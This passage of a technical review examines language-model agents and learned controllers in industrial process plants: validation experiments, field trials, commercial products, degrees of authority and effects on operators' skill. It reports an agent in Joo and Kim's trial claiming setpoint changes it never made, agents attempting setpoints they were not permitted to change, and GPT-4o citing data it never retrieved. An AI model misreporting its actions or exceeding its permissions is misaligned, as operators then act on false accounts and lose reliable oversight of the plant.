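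| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rig | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing rig | Pump degradation | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing rig | Clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing rig | Sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing rig | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled heat exchange | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened outlet pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

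The reported totals for the mixing rig are 60 successes in 60 runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 in 60 for GPT-4o-mini, but five faults at ten runs each make only 50 runs per model. The other ten are probably each model's earlier fault-free runs, because each total is exactly ten successes higher than the sum for the five faults. On faults alone, the scores are therefore 50 of 50 and 41 of 50, which lowers GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 85% to 82%. GPT-4.1-mini's 50 successes are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

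GPT-4o-mini made errors in both the action step and the planning step. With a degraded main pump, the action step switched on everything the chosen state needed, but often switched on the main pump too. Of the 184 activations in those runs, 71 were extra. With a faulty sensor, the planning step often chose the bypass although the main route still worked, and the action step then carried out the wrong plan correctly. Neither model ever left out an actuator that the chosen state required.

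Telling the model what was wrong repaired 4 of the 9 runs that needed correcting under pump degradation and 2 of the 6 under the sensor fault. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which language models were asked to find valid routes through randomly generated state machines and given up to five corrections. On 20 machines with 25 states each, GPT-4o found a valid route in 16 at the first attempt and in all 20 after corrections. Llama 3.2, a small open model, went from 5 to 6. It often proposed a route that the program had already rejected, even though the new prompt told it not to. Feedback seems to help a model correct a slip but rarely a misreading of the problem.

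The second plant is a stirred-tank reactor, in which a reaction produces heat and a cooling jacket removes it. Three PID loops control the temperature, level and feed flow. The language model proposes a new setpoint for each loop, and the loops adjust the valves. If deposits reduce the cooling, the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The remedy is to lower the feed so that the reaction produces less heat, which keeps the reactor safe but reduces its output.

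GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Most of the gap comes from the runs with a stuck cooling valve, where GPT-4.1-mini needed about two extra attempts on average but always reached a safe answer. GPT-4o-mini either passed on the first attempt or kept proposing setpoints that failed the simulation until it reached the limit of five. A run counted as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the reactor kept running, so the scores measure the language model's performance, not plant safety.

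Both plants make the checking look more reliable than it would be in practice. In the tutorial's version of the reactor, the simulated plant serves as its own digital twin, so the check uses a perfect model. A real reactor's twin would have somewhat wrong values for things like the thickness of the deposits, so the check could approve a setpoint that the reactor cannot hold.

### How much the checking contributes

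These trials always included validation, so they cannot show what it adds. In the *OperAItor* experiments, Vyas and Mercangöz ran the same agent with and without validation. Their simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has 8 control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks that the agent cannot bypass. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios end in a plant stop.

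They compared five ways to check a command: confirming only that it is legal, a second language-model call acting as judge, a digital twin, a set of fixed rules, and the fixed rules plus a simulation. The rules apply to a record that the agent must file with each command. The evidence it cites must be in the measurement log, the record must name the hazard, and the agent must have authority for the step and have followed the operating procedure.

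When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios without validation, 5 with either the digital twin or the fixed rules, and 11 with the language-model judge. In a second set-up, where the agent acted only on new alarms or pump failures, GPT-5 nano had 5 to 7 stops whatever the check, and Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B had 7 or 8. Checking may matter more when an agent acts often and has more chances to do harm, but the two set-ups also differed in how they diagnosed faults and worded rejections. Llama 3.2 improved the most in the second set-up, from 13 stops without validation to 7 with the fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

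A limit check can allow a harmful command. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which was within the allowed limits but drew out even more liquid. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes with no agent. With the digital twin in place, the agent instead reduced the feed and changed a column temperature, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

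The fall from 18 stops to about 7 probably overstates what a language model would add to a real plant. Most of the arrangements failed in seven scenarios. Eight of the other eleven include a stopped pump with a healthy standby beside it, and the main remedy was to start the standby. The simulated plant has no automatic rule for this, but real plants commonly do, and such a rule could start the standby within seconds. The tutorial advises against using a language model where rules already cover the problem.

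### How close the model gets to the valve

Other designs differ in how much they put between the language model and the equipment. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) routes everything through the digital twin. The twin describes the machines' current state for the prompt and offers a list of services, which are operations that other software may call. The language model receives production-line events and new user tasks as text. It chooses which services to use, and a program converts its answer into calls to the twin.

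This chain can therefore start from a person's request, whereas the one described by Vyas and colleagues starts when a fault occurs. Xia lists among its limits a heavy dependence on how well the digital twin describes the equipment and a continuing need for people to step in when safety is at stake. Much of the work concerns modular production lines, which move in separate steps, unlike a refinery, which runs continuously.

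At the other extreme, the language model is the controller. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, built a greenhouse about half a metre wide with a heater, a fan and a live plant. They asked GPT-4o in plain words which heater and fan settings would bring the greenhouse to a target temperature. The simplest version, which had no tools, followed the target reasonably well. Giving the model a database of past experiments or a prediction program changed how it used the heater and fan but did not reliably make it more accurate. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for less use of the fan did reduce fan use, but made the controller somewhat less accurate when the target temperature fell. An operator could change the controller's priorities this way without redesigning it.

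The logged decisions also contain plain errors, including two that a few lines of fixed logic could have caught. In the first, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. The search for past data failed partway, and GPT-4o set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which cools the greenhouse. It cited historical data it had never retrieved. In the second, the target was 30 °C, and the prediction program gave 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat. GPT-4o chose 80%, saying full heat might overshoot, and the log wrongly lists 80% as the setting closest to the target.

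Given the same temperatures but a different prediction program, GPT-4o chose full heat. The second program predicted 28.97 °C at full heat, more than a degree lower than the first. Two reasonable models of the same small box can differ by more than a degree, which is a reason for caution about trials in which the digital twin is a perfect copy.

In the 2025 study, Vyas and Mercangöz also let a language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan blew on one of them. Programs checked each proposed setting and sent bad ones back to the model. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for a PID controller. On a simulated copy, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees and the PID controller's was 0.21. Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar, which is fair for the hardware but not for the simulation, where GPT-3.5's error was about three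 times the PID controller's.

One reason, judging from their logs, seems to be that the language models did the physics badly, for example by ignoring heat losses or treating 30 seconds of heating as a single step. In one comparison, the predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, although the true temperature had risen by little more than half a degree. These errors are a good reason to leave the simulation to an ordinary program, as the later design does.

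### Which faults can wait half a minute

A mixing-rig run with GPT-4.1-mini took 32.7 seconds on average. A single planning call took 2.4 seconds, and an action call took 2.2 seconds. Repeated steps, database queries, simulation and checking accounted for the rest.

The agent's delay hardly matters for a slow temperature drift. If the 80 °C tank is cooling by 0.1 °C a minute, it loses about 0.05 °C while the agent works. Compressor surge happens much faster. When the flow through a compressor falls too low, the gas can briefly run backwards, and the reversal can repeat every second or two and damage the machine. At one reversal every two seconds, 16 would occur before the agent finished. Even one planning call takes too long, so plants leave surge protection to a dedicated controller that quickly opens a recycle valve.

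Many faults fall between these extremes. In the fastest scenario in the *OperAItor* plant, a pump failure leads to a shutdown in about seven minutes, while the slowest scenario takes more than three hours. Vyas and Mercangöz measured average decision times from 8 seconds, for GPT-5 nano without validation, to 405 seconds, for Mistral 7B with the digital twin. In a separate test, the monitoring program needed two minutes to confirm the pump failure, which would leave the agent about five minutes. Mistral 7B with the digital twin would typically miss that deadline, and so would Qwen3 8B, which averaged 336 seconds. The published results do not reflect these delays because the simulated clock stopped while the agent worked. Both models ran on a local graphics processor, so faster hardware would help.

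A plant that keeps changing while the agent works can also make the agent slower. On the real heaters in the 2025 study, a decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 on the simulated copy. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference mainly to the heaters staying on while the model worked. The temperatures no longer matched the expected values, so the model needed more rounds of correction. An agent could avoid some of these corrections by planning from the state the plant will probably be in when the answer arrives.

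For fast processes, a language model can design the controller in advance. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, count this kind of design work among the direct uses of language models in control engineering. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes a conventional controller from a simulation of the plant, and an optimisation program then tunes it. The controller runs without the language model, so it reacts as fast as any other conventional controller. In a single run on a simulated gas preheater, tuning reduced the combined measure of control error by about 26.5% from the language model's initial settings. This figure is not a comparison with an engineer's settings.

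### Newer models on real equipment

Most of the models in these trials are small and old. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025, and Vyas and colleagues chose them because they are cheap and fast. Joo and Kim used much more capable models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, and let them change setpoints on the real air-handling plant, which uses commercial equipment to dry and condition the air of a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day.

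The agent received a goal in words. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of its moisture, to between −24 and −21 °C. In six, it was to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. A fixed program checked every command, and no digital twin tested the agent's proposals. The program checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. If a command passed, the program wrote the new value and read it back.

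The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The dew point took 15 to 21 minutes and the chamber temperature about an hour, so a delay of half a minute would have made no difference. In one of the two failed runs, the agent issued no command for three hours but reported setpoint changes it had not made. The other ended after the program rejected five commands in a row.

The program refused 25 of the 61 commands it received, but Joo and Kim had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could change or how far. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint the agents were not allowed to change. Eleven of these were for the chilled-water temperature. In those cases the agents were following sound advice, because the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting that temperature together with the supply air.

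These runs are better evidence than the simulations are that an agent can carry a request through to a change in a real process. But the task was much easier than recovering from a fault, because the agent could change only one setpoint in each run and the equipment was working normally. No operator or conventional controller attempted the same task for comparison.

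## How much authority deployed systems have over the plant

In Joo and Kim's trials, language-model agents changed setpoints on working equipment without asking anyone first. Few commercial products give a language model that much freedom, although suppliers use the words "agent" and "autonomous" even for software that can only send an alert. What the software may do to the plant is more informative than these labels, and the systems that suppliers have announced fall into five degrees of authority. The examples use the tank that should be at 80 °C.

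| Degree | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answering from data | Look up and explain readings and records | "The tank has been at 77 °C for 20 minutes" |
| 2. Predicting | Warn of what is likely to happen | "The low-temperature alarm will sound in about ten minutes" |
| 3. Recommending | Propose an action for a person to carry out | "Open the steam valve from 40% to 46%" |
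| 4. Writing after approval | Change a value once a person agrees | Opens the valve to 46% when the operator clicks "accept" |
| 5. Writing alone within limits | Change values without asking, inside a range that engineers have set | Moves the valve as it sees fit between 30% and 60% |

Systems have write access only from the fourth degree of authority upward. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a system that recommends actions is at level 3 or 4, one that writes after approval is at level 5, and one that writes on its own is at level 7 or above.

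A system with a high degree of authority may lack the abilities listed above it in the table. For example, a controller can move valves without being able to answer questions. One product can also have different degrees of authority for different tasks. The scale does not measure how much a system can affect the plant. Software that may move one valve by 2% without approval has the fifth degree of authority, but it can do less damage than a bad recommendation to restart a whole unit.

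### Answers about cleaning cycles

The conversational system with the most detailed published record from a working plant has very little authority. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for the cleaning system at a VivaWild Beverages plant. The plant cleans its equipment in place by running rinse water, alkali, acid and sanitiser through it in a fixed order. The existing controllers still run each cycle, with their logic unchanged.

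The new software reads the sensors. Programs with fixed rules label the state of each cleaning run and raise alarms, while a language model answers operators' questions about the same data, such as why the flow was low during the alkaline wash. The alarms do not depend on the language model, so a slow or wrong answer cannot delay an alarm. The language model therefore has the first degree of authority, and the rules add early warnings of wear.

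González-Potes and colleagues checked samples of the model's answers against the logs and found a median numerical error below 3%. That is accurate enough to reveal a pump delivering 10% less than it should, one of their examples of a fault worth catching early. But at 75 °C, a 3% error is more than 2 degrees, enough to hide a slight temperature drift or suggest one that isn't there. Up to half of the audited figures could also have been further off than the median, and the median doesn't show by how much.

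The software monitored 24 complete cleaning cycles over six months, probably less than a seventh of the total, since the plant runs one to three a day. The researchers analysed three of the 24: one normal cycle, one with early signs of wear and one with several problems at once. They argue that a hundred successful cycles in a row would be no evidence that the software can diagnose faults. This is a fair reason for including unusual cycles, but three hand-picked cases cannot show how often the diagnosis is wrong.

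The sanitising stages stayed within specification 100% of the time in the three runs, but this was due to the existing controllers and had little to do with the assistant.

### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

Honeywell (2025) reported early results from a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The assistant monitors the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of the crude until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. It forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Operators decided how to respond, which puts the assistant at the second degree.

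Twelve minutes is useful. A console operator could radio the field operator, have a valve checked and still have time to cut the feed. But Honeywell does not give the number of warnings that came to nothing or the number of events that the assistant missed. Two standard measures need those numbers:

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

recall = events forecast ÷ all events

If the assistant gave five warnings during a period with five events, and all were correct, its precision and recall are both 100%. If it gave 50 warnings during a period with 20 events, and five were correct, its precision is 10% and its recall is 25%. Honeywell's result is compatible with either case. In the second case, operators would have received 45 false warnings and no warning of 15 events.

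Honeywell could have measured the 12 minutes from warning to alarm only in events where the alarm eventually sounded. If operators acted early enough to prevent the alarm, Honeywell could only have estimated the time. It does not say which of the five events ended in an alarm.

There is also no comparison with simpler methods. Setting an ordinary alarm limit a little tighter would give earlier warnings, but also more false alarms. A fair test would compare the assistant with that tighter limit at the same number of false alarms, or switch the assistant's display on and off in alternate weeks and count the upsets in each.

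In June, Honeywell (2026) reported an average of 5 to 10 minutes' warning across multiple pilots. This is shorter than the Port Arthur average, and Honeywell again gave no figures for false alarms or missed events.

### Recommendations and who carries them out

ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, announced four agents in September 2026. The first models how thousands of measurements normally move together and flags departures before conventional alarms sound. The second suggests a remedy based on engineering documents and operating procedures. The other two record what operators say or type during the shift and draft the handover. ControlRooms doesn't describe any way for the agents to change values in the control system, so its account supports the third degree of authority but no higher.

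The company says it is "live at over 30 plants globally". It launched the four-agent system in the same announcement, so some of those plants may have been using earlier software. It also says the first agent reduces false positives but gives no false-positive rate from before or after its use. Its most specific financial figure is one customer's projection of $25 million in additional operating earnings by 2030.

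In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. One picks out the most important alarms when many go off at once, and another finds out why an automatic start-up sequence has stalled. The other three look for equipment wear, root causes of faults and badly tuned control loops. Emerson scheduled the launch of these five for the fall and plans 28 more.

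Emerson says the agents work in the background, "taking action with human approval", which matches the fourth degree. However, its descriptions of the five agents mention only alerts, diagnoses and recommendations, and engineers review the tuning agent's suggestions. Emerson gives no example of an agent changing a value after an operator agreed, so the third degree is the safer placement.

Emerson offers two anecdotes as evidence. In one, the start-up agent took seconds to find the unmet condition that was blocking a sequence, a search that Emerson says used to take hours. An engineer can check such an answer by looking at the condition. In the other, an agent detected a subtle equipment anomaly at a large utility before it became critical, which Emerson says prevented costly downtime. This claim is much harder to confirm because nobody knows whether the equipment would have failed.

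Operators do not converse with these agents in the usual sense. Emerson contrasts them with "chatbot-style interfaces" and sells a separate product, Ovation Virtual Advisor, for questions in ordinary language. AspenTech's adviser AVA does converse, but in the crude-unit demonstration it too only made recommendations.

### Experion Cognition and the Borouge trial

Honeywell claims more authority for Experion Cognition, which it introduced in June 2026 and planned to start selling in the third quarter. It says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on behalf of the operator.

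Honeywell's staff have described the same action in two ways. Suppose the thermometer on the 80 °C tank drifts low, so that the loop overheats the liquid without setting off an alarm. Experion Cognition can detect the drift and give the controller a calculated temperature instead of the faulty reading. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes this swap as automatic, which is the fifth degree. Graeme Laycock, a Honeywell design director, described the fourth degree when he told Control that the software makes changes the user has approved, and that users can pause it and review its planned changes. Perhaps each plant can choose between the two, but neither account makes this clear.

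Replacing a measured temperature with a calculated one in a control loop has the same effect as moving the valve, because the controller adjusts the valve according to whatever temperature it receives. A wrong calculated value would do the same harm as a faulty thermometer.

The language model has a limited role in such actions. Honeywell runs a small one on computers at the plant to turn written procedures into automated instructions. Where no procedure exists, the software interviews an engineer to work out the steps. Process experts then check every instruction before operators can use it. Colin Hams, who manages the product, told Control Global that "we're not generating this on the fly at runtime", because AI can hallucinate. The design by Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, uses the language model during the fault. Honeywell's approach gives people more time to find mistakes, but it can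 respond only to situations that someone has prepared for.

Experion Cognition normally runs at level 3 of the Purdue model and can run at level 2, alongside the operators' screens, with no internet connection. Both levels are closer to the process than levels 4 and 5, where CISA places typical uses of language models.

Honeywell demonstrated the platform at the petrochemical complex that Borouge runs in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge says the trial took place in live production and showed the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are estimates of potential gains, and "up to" sets no minimum. Neither company names a value that the software changed at Ruwais or says whether an operator approved each change. The product belongs at the fourth degree, and at the fifth for some actions, but the public evidence does not show which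 degree the trial reached.

Jim Masso, who heads Honeywell's process automation business, says that Experion Cognition "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge's more modest plan is to demonstrate the potential further and assess whether to extend the technology to more of its plants.

The other pilots that Control Global lists appear to give the systems less authority. Chevron has deployed alarm guidance, TotalEnergies gets predictive alerts, and ADNOC Gas tried the agents that detect faulty sensors and unusual process behaviour. Control Global reports faster responses at Chevron and fewer unplanned stops at TotalEnergies' coker, but gives no figures for either.

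An earlier demonstration came closer to conversational control. In Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025), Laycock describes an assistant that takes typed or spoken requests, such as to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature is reached. The assistant asks the user to confirm the action, though asking for approval doesn't establish how well that approval works as a safeguard. If the assistant then makes the reduction itself, this combines the fourth and fifth degrees, because a person approves the rule in advance but nobody approves the reduction when it happens, perhaps hours later under a different crew.

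### Learned controllers that act directly

The clearest cases of the fifth degree involve no conversation. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several of its reinforcement-learning controllers "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. An amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive those gases off, and pumps recirculate it. Circulating too little solution leaves the natural gas impure, while circulating too much wastes steam and power, so a controller that closely matches the flow to the amount needed can save energy.

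Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant to train the controllers and test their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The controllers work through the plant's existing control system, and Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the safety and interlock functions stayed intact.

Yokogawa reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, along with a significant decrease in manual intervention by operators. These results are stronger evidence than Borouge's estimates of potential savings because they come from a named, operating plant and an Aramco executive endorsed the project in the same announcement. But Yokogawa says a detailed evaluation is still under way, and it does not describe the baseline.

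The baseline matters because steam use depends on the amount of gas the plant treats and the share of acid gas in it. If steam use fell by 12% between two months while the amount of gas fell by 8%, steam per unit of gas would have fallen to 0.88 ÷ 0.92 = 0.957 of its old value, a saving of only about 4%. Yokogawa may well have corrected for this, but it says only that the results held despite changes in ambient conditions. It does not say whether they held despite changes in the gas, or how close the treated gas ran to its purity limit. The saving also depends on how well the old controllers were tuned, since well-tuned conventional APC might have captured part of it.

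The same learning method has controlled a column at the Japanese company ENEOS. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the controller adjusted setpoints without operator intervention and cut the column's steam use by about 40%. After a routine shutdown, it resumed control without retraining. The saving is much larger than at Fadhili, but it covers a single column. The controller also made better use of waste heat, so the column's total heat demand may have fallen by less than its steam use.

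Imubit, an American supplier, sells a controller that learns from a unit's operating history. Every minute or so, it writes new targets to the plant's existing APC or DCS, within limits set by plant engineers. Operators can switch it off, so its authority depends partly on them. Imubit acknowledges that the controller's value depends on whether operators trust its moves enough to leave it on. The percentage of time they keep such a controller running would therefore be a useful figure.

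Plants can grant this authority in stages. For oil and gas plants, Imubit suggests starting with one unit in advisory mode, where operators compare each recommended move with their own judgement. The plant then lets the controller make the moves itself, and extends it to other units if the results hold up. Because the same software can move from the third degree to the fifth in this way, a supplier's list of installations is hard to interpret without knowing how many are still advisory.

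Learned controllers have the same kind of power over the plant that software already had. Petromidia's APC, for example, already changes unit settings without anyone's approval. The difference is that engineers train a learned controller instead of writing down a model and an optimisation problem. Plants may have accepted learned controllers at the fifth degree because they fit into a place in the control system that APC has occupied for decades.

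### Do the systems that converse only advise?

These cases suggest that most conversational systems advise, while most systems that act on their own don't hold conversations. The table gives the highest degree of authority that the public evidence supports for each system.

| System | Does it converse? | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning supervisor, VivaWild | Yes | Answering, with rule-based warnings | Journal article, three runs analysed |
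| Experion Operations Assistant, Port Arthur | Not mentioned | Predicting | Supplier's early results, five events |
| ControlRooms agents | Partly: they take spoken and typed notes | Recommending | Supplier's description, no plant named |
| Ovation agents | No, a separate adviser does | Recommending; supplier also claims writing after approval | Two anecdotes, no plant named |
| Experion Cognition | Yes | Writing after approval, alone for some actions | Product descriptions; authority used at Ruwais unclear |
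| SUPCON TPT2 | Yes | Writing alone, as claimed | Product descriptions, no plant named |
| Yokogawa controllers, Fadhili | No | Writing alone | Supplier's initial results, named plant |
| Yokogawa controller, ENEOS | No | Writing alone | Case study in a trade magazine |
| Imubit controller | Not mentioned | Writing alone | Supplier's description, no plant named |

Deployed systems only partly fit a division between software that converses and software that acts. In the Fadhili and ENEOS deployments, which each have a named site and a reported saving, the software that writes to the control system on its own is a learned controller without a language interface. But Experion Cognition both converses and acts. Nor do all systems that don't converse have high authority, since the Port Arthur assistant only predicts and Emerson's agents mainly recommend.

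The most direct counterexample is TPT2, from SUPCON, a large Chinese supplier of control systems. The model is trained on time series, which are long records of plant measurements, instead of mainly on text. In November 2025 SUPCON said that TPT2 had a natural-language interface for operators and engineers. SUPCON's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) says that TPT2 lets plants "autonomously execute operational decisions in real time". ManufacturingTomorrow's *SUPCON Showcases the Path to Autonomous Operations* (2026) carries a company statement that the software feeds its decisions back into the control system without manual intervention.

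SUPCON does not describe a plant where TPT2 both runs a closed loop and provides a language interface. It names no site, does not list the values TPT2 may change and reports no results. It is also unclear whether operators can use the language interface to change what the closed loop does or only to ask about it. If they can only ask, TPT2 is a learned controller with a separate chat interface.

That possibility suggests that a narrower pattern may hold for the parts of a product instead of the whole. In Experion Cognition, the language model helps prepare instructions, and experts check them before any fault occurs. SUPCON stresses that the forecasting model in TPT2 is unlike a standard large language model. In both products, the language component does not seem to choose valve positions or setpoints while the plant is running.

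Joo and Kim's experiment is an exception even to the narrower version, because their language models chose the setpoint values themselves. So the combination is technically possible, at least for slow processes with one setpoint to change. But this was a research trial on an air-handling plant, not a product that a refinery has bought.

The division probably exists partly because learned controllers are easier to test. A learned controller has a fixed list of inputs and outputs, so engineers can run it through thousands of simulated disturbances before connecting it to the plant. They cannot do the same for every sentence an operator might type to a language model. Another likely reason is that a language model's delays and varying answers cause fewer problems when it advises than when it controls, because a person has time to reject a poor suggestion.

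The sample is small, though, and most of it comes from companies' announcements. Suppliers have more reason to publicise successful trials than ones that customers abandoned. Plants may also have given conversational agents write access without announcing it.

### How far the research has got

A review of published research avoids some of that selection, though it covers many industries besides process plants. Henkel and colleagues searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 publications and kept 88. To qualify, a system had to use a large language model or a similar general-purpose model in its decisions and do more than generate text.

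Henkel and colleagues recorded what each of 88 systems was for, allowing several purposes per publication. They found that 71 systems assisted users and 23 did some form of control. Because many systems had more than one purpose, user assistance made up only 30.9% of the 230 purposes recorded, and control 10.0%. In the earlier review of conventional industrial agents that they use for comparison, control made up 15.3% of purposes and user assistance did not appear.

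This supports the idea that language models have mostly gone into advisory roles. But of the 88 publications, 71 describe systems that assist users and 23 describe systems that control something, so at least 6 must describe systems that do both. The number could be as high as 23, because Henkel and colleagues do not report the combinations. Assistance also need not involve a conversation.

The review also graded maturity on the nine-point scale of technology readiness levels.

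| Readiness level | Meaning | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 (9.1%) |

Even the top group can include prototypes, so at most eight systems are in routine use. The limitation the publications mentioned most often was weak evidence that results would carry over to real conditions, for instance because tests used only simulations or a single site.

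These figures probably understate what companies are running today. Suppliers tend to announce installations in press releases, which the review did not cover, and its search predates the Port Arthur results and every product announced in 2026. The review also includes little about refineries and chemical works. Its largest group, with 34 publications, covers power grids, cloud computing, transport and buildings.

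The more recent *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) similarly says that most industrial deployments of agents still monitor and notify, while people make the decisions. Krans and Idzikowski work for ACS, an American firm that designs and builds control systems, and this is their judgement; they give no count of deployments. They expect agents to progress next to recommendations tested on digital twins, and then to autonomy in narrow, well-understood processes.

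Krans and Idzikowski also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules about how those tools may interact with critical systems. An operator who describes an upset to a general-purpose chatbot and types the suggested setpoint into the DCS has given that chatbot the third degree of authority. Suppliers would not announce such a case, and the plant's managers might not know about it.

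## What happens to operators' awareness, workload and skill

Operators still have to run the unit when the AI can't help, whether they normally type a chatbot's suggested setpoints into the DCS or a learned controller moves the valves for them. Situation awareness, automation bias and skill loss all affect how well they cope when that happens, and the three are easy to confuse.

Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the usual account, which divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. On the 80 °C tank, an operator might notice that the steam valve is 90% open instead of the usual 40% or so, work out that deposits are building up on the heating coil, and predict that the valve will be fully open by evening and the temperature will then fall.

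Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds: acting on wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. An operator shows automation bias by accepting an agent's explanation that the valve is open because the feed is cold, without checking the feed temperature.

Operators lose skill more slowly. An operator may know that the coil is fouled and rightly doubt the agent, but overshoot badly when positioning the valve because they last did it two years ago.

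An operator who has lost awareness of the process can regain it after a few minutes of looking at trends, and better screens help with this. They do almost nothing to restore lost skill, which takes weeks of practice to rebuild.

In Dave Strobhar's story of the broken belt, only one of the two operators foresaw the APC's feed cut and prevented it, which shows how much projection matters. The other operator may have lost that skill or never had it, but either way, conventional APC was enough to cause the problem.

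### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic case against assuming that automation makes the operator's job easier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Process control was her main example. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, including faults that nobody foresaw.
2. While the automation works, the operator's job is to watch it. People do this badly. Even motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.
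3. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. The tank stays at 80 °C while the valve creeps open, and the temperature falls only when the valve has no travel left.
4. The operator then has to take over without a current picture of the process. Someone controlling by hand builds that picture continuously, but someone who has only been watching has to build it while the process is moving.
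5. Taking over also requires manual skill and working knowledge of the process, and both fade without use.
6. The automation has usually failed because something is abnormal, so the operator needs more skill than routine control ever required.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, which operators rarely have to take over from, may need the largest investment in training. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant bring skills from years of manual control, and that their successors won't have those skills. If so, a plant could run well for a decade before anyone notices the loss of skill.

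Automation can make a plant safer even if operators become worse at taking over, because they have to take over less often. Suppose operators take over 20 times a year and fail in 5% of cases, which gives one failure a year. If automation cuts the takeovers to four and the failure rate triples to 15%, the plant has 0.6 failures a year. The failure rate would have to reach 25% to cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would also have to weigh how bad each failure is, since the rare cases Bainbridge describes may well be the worst.

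Nuclear control rooms offer some evidence that automation changes the kinds of error operators make as well as reducing errors. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the reported share of incidents due to human error fell from 49% to 41% when control rooms moved to digital screens. Operators also made new kinds of error, such as losing their way between displays or mistaking which mode a system was in.

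### What an explanation could restore

Unlike the automation Bainbridge wrote about, a language-model agent can answer questions, which seems most useful when an operator takes over control. The operator could ask what has changed since midnight and learn that the steam valve has gone from 40% to 90% open to hold the same temperature. That one sentence would reveal the hidden fault and provide much of the context the operator lacks.

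An agent's account of its actions has to be true, but one of Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes it had never made. A false history could leave the operator worse off than no history, because every later decision would start from it.

Explanations help less during long periods of uneventful monitoring. An agent that only answers questions does not help an operator who has stopped paying attention. One that sends unprompted messages might, but those messages compete with alarms for the operator's attention.

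The agent could either improve or weaken operators' knowledge of the unit. A new operator who asks it "why did the pressure rise?" twenty times a shift may learn the unit faster than one who has nobody to ask. But an operator who is always given the diagnosis does not practise making one. Explanations also do not replace practice in moving the valves manually, which is a reason for drills without the agent.

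Explanations also help little in cases that designers didn't foresee. If a fault doesn't appear in the plant's records, simulations or procedures, the agent has little to base an explanation on, though it may still produce a fluent one.

Researchers have studied systems that explain themselves, but the tasks can be quite different from running a refinery. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes six studies in which people responded to a machine's proposals. Several involved choosing plans for unmanned vehicles, and one involved air traffic control. In some of them, participants checked the proposals against criteria that the experimenters supplied, which a console operator does not have when judging a plausible diagnosis of an unfamiliar upset.

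### An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant

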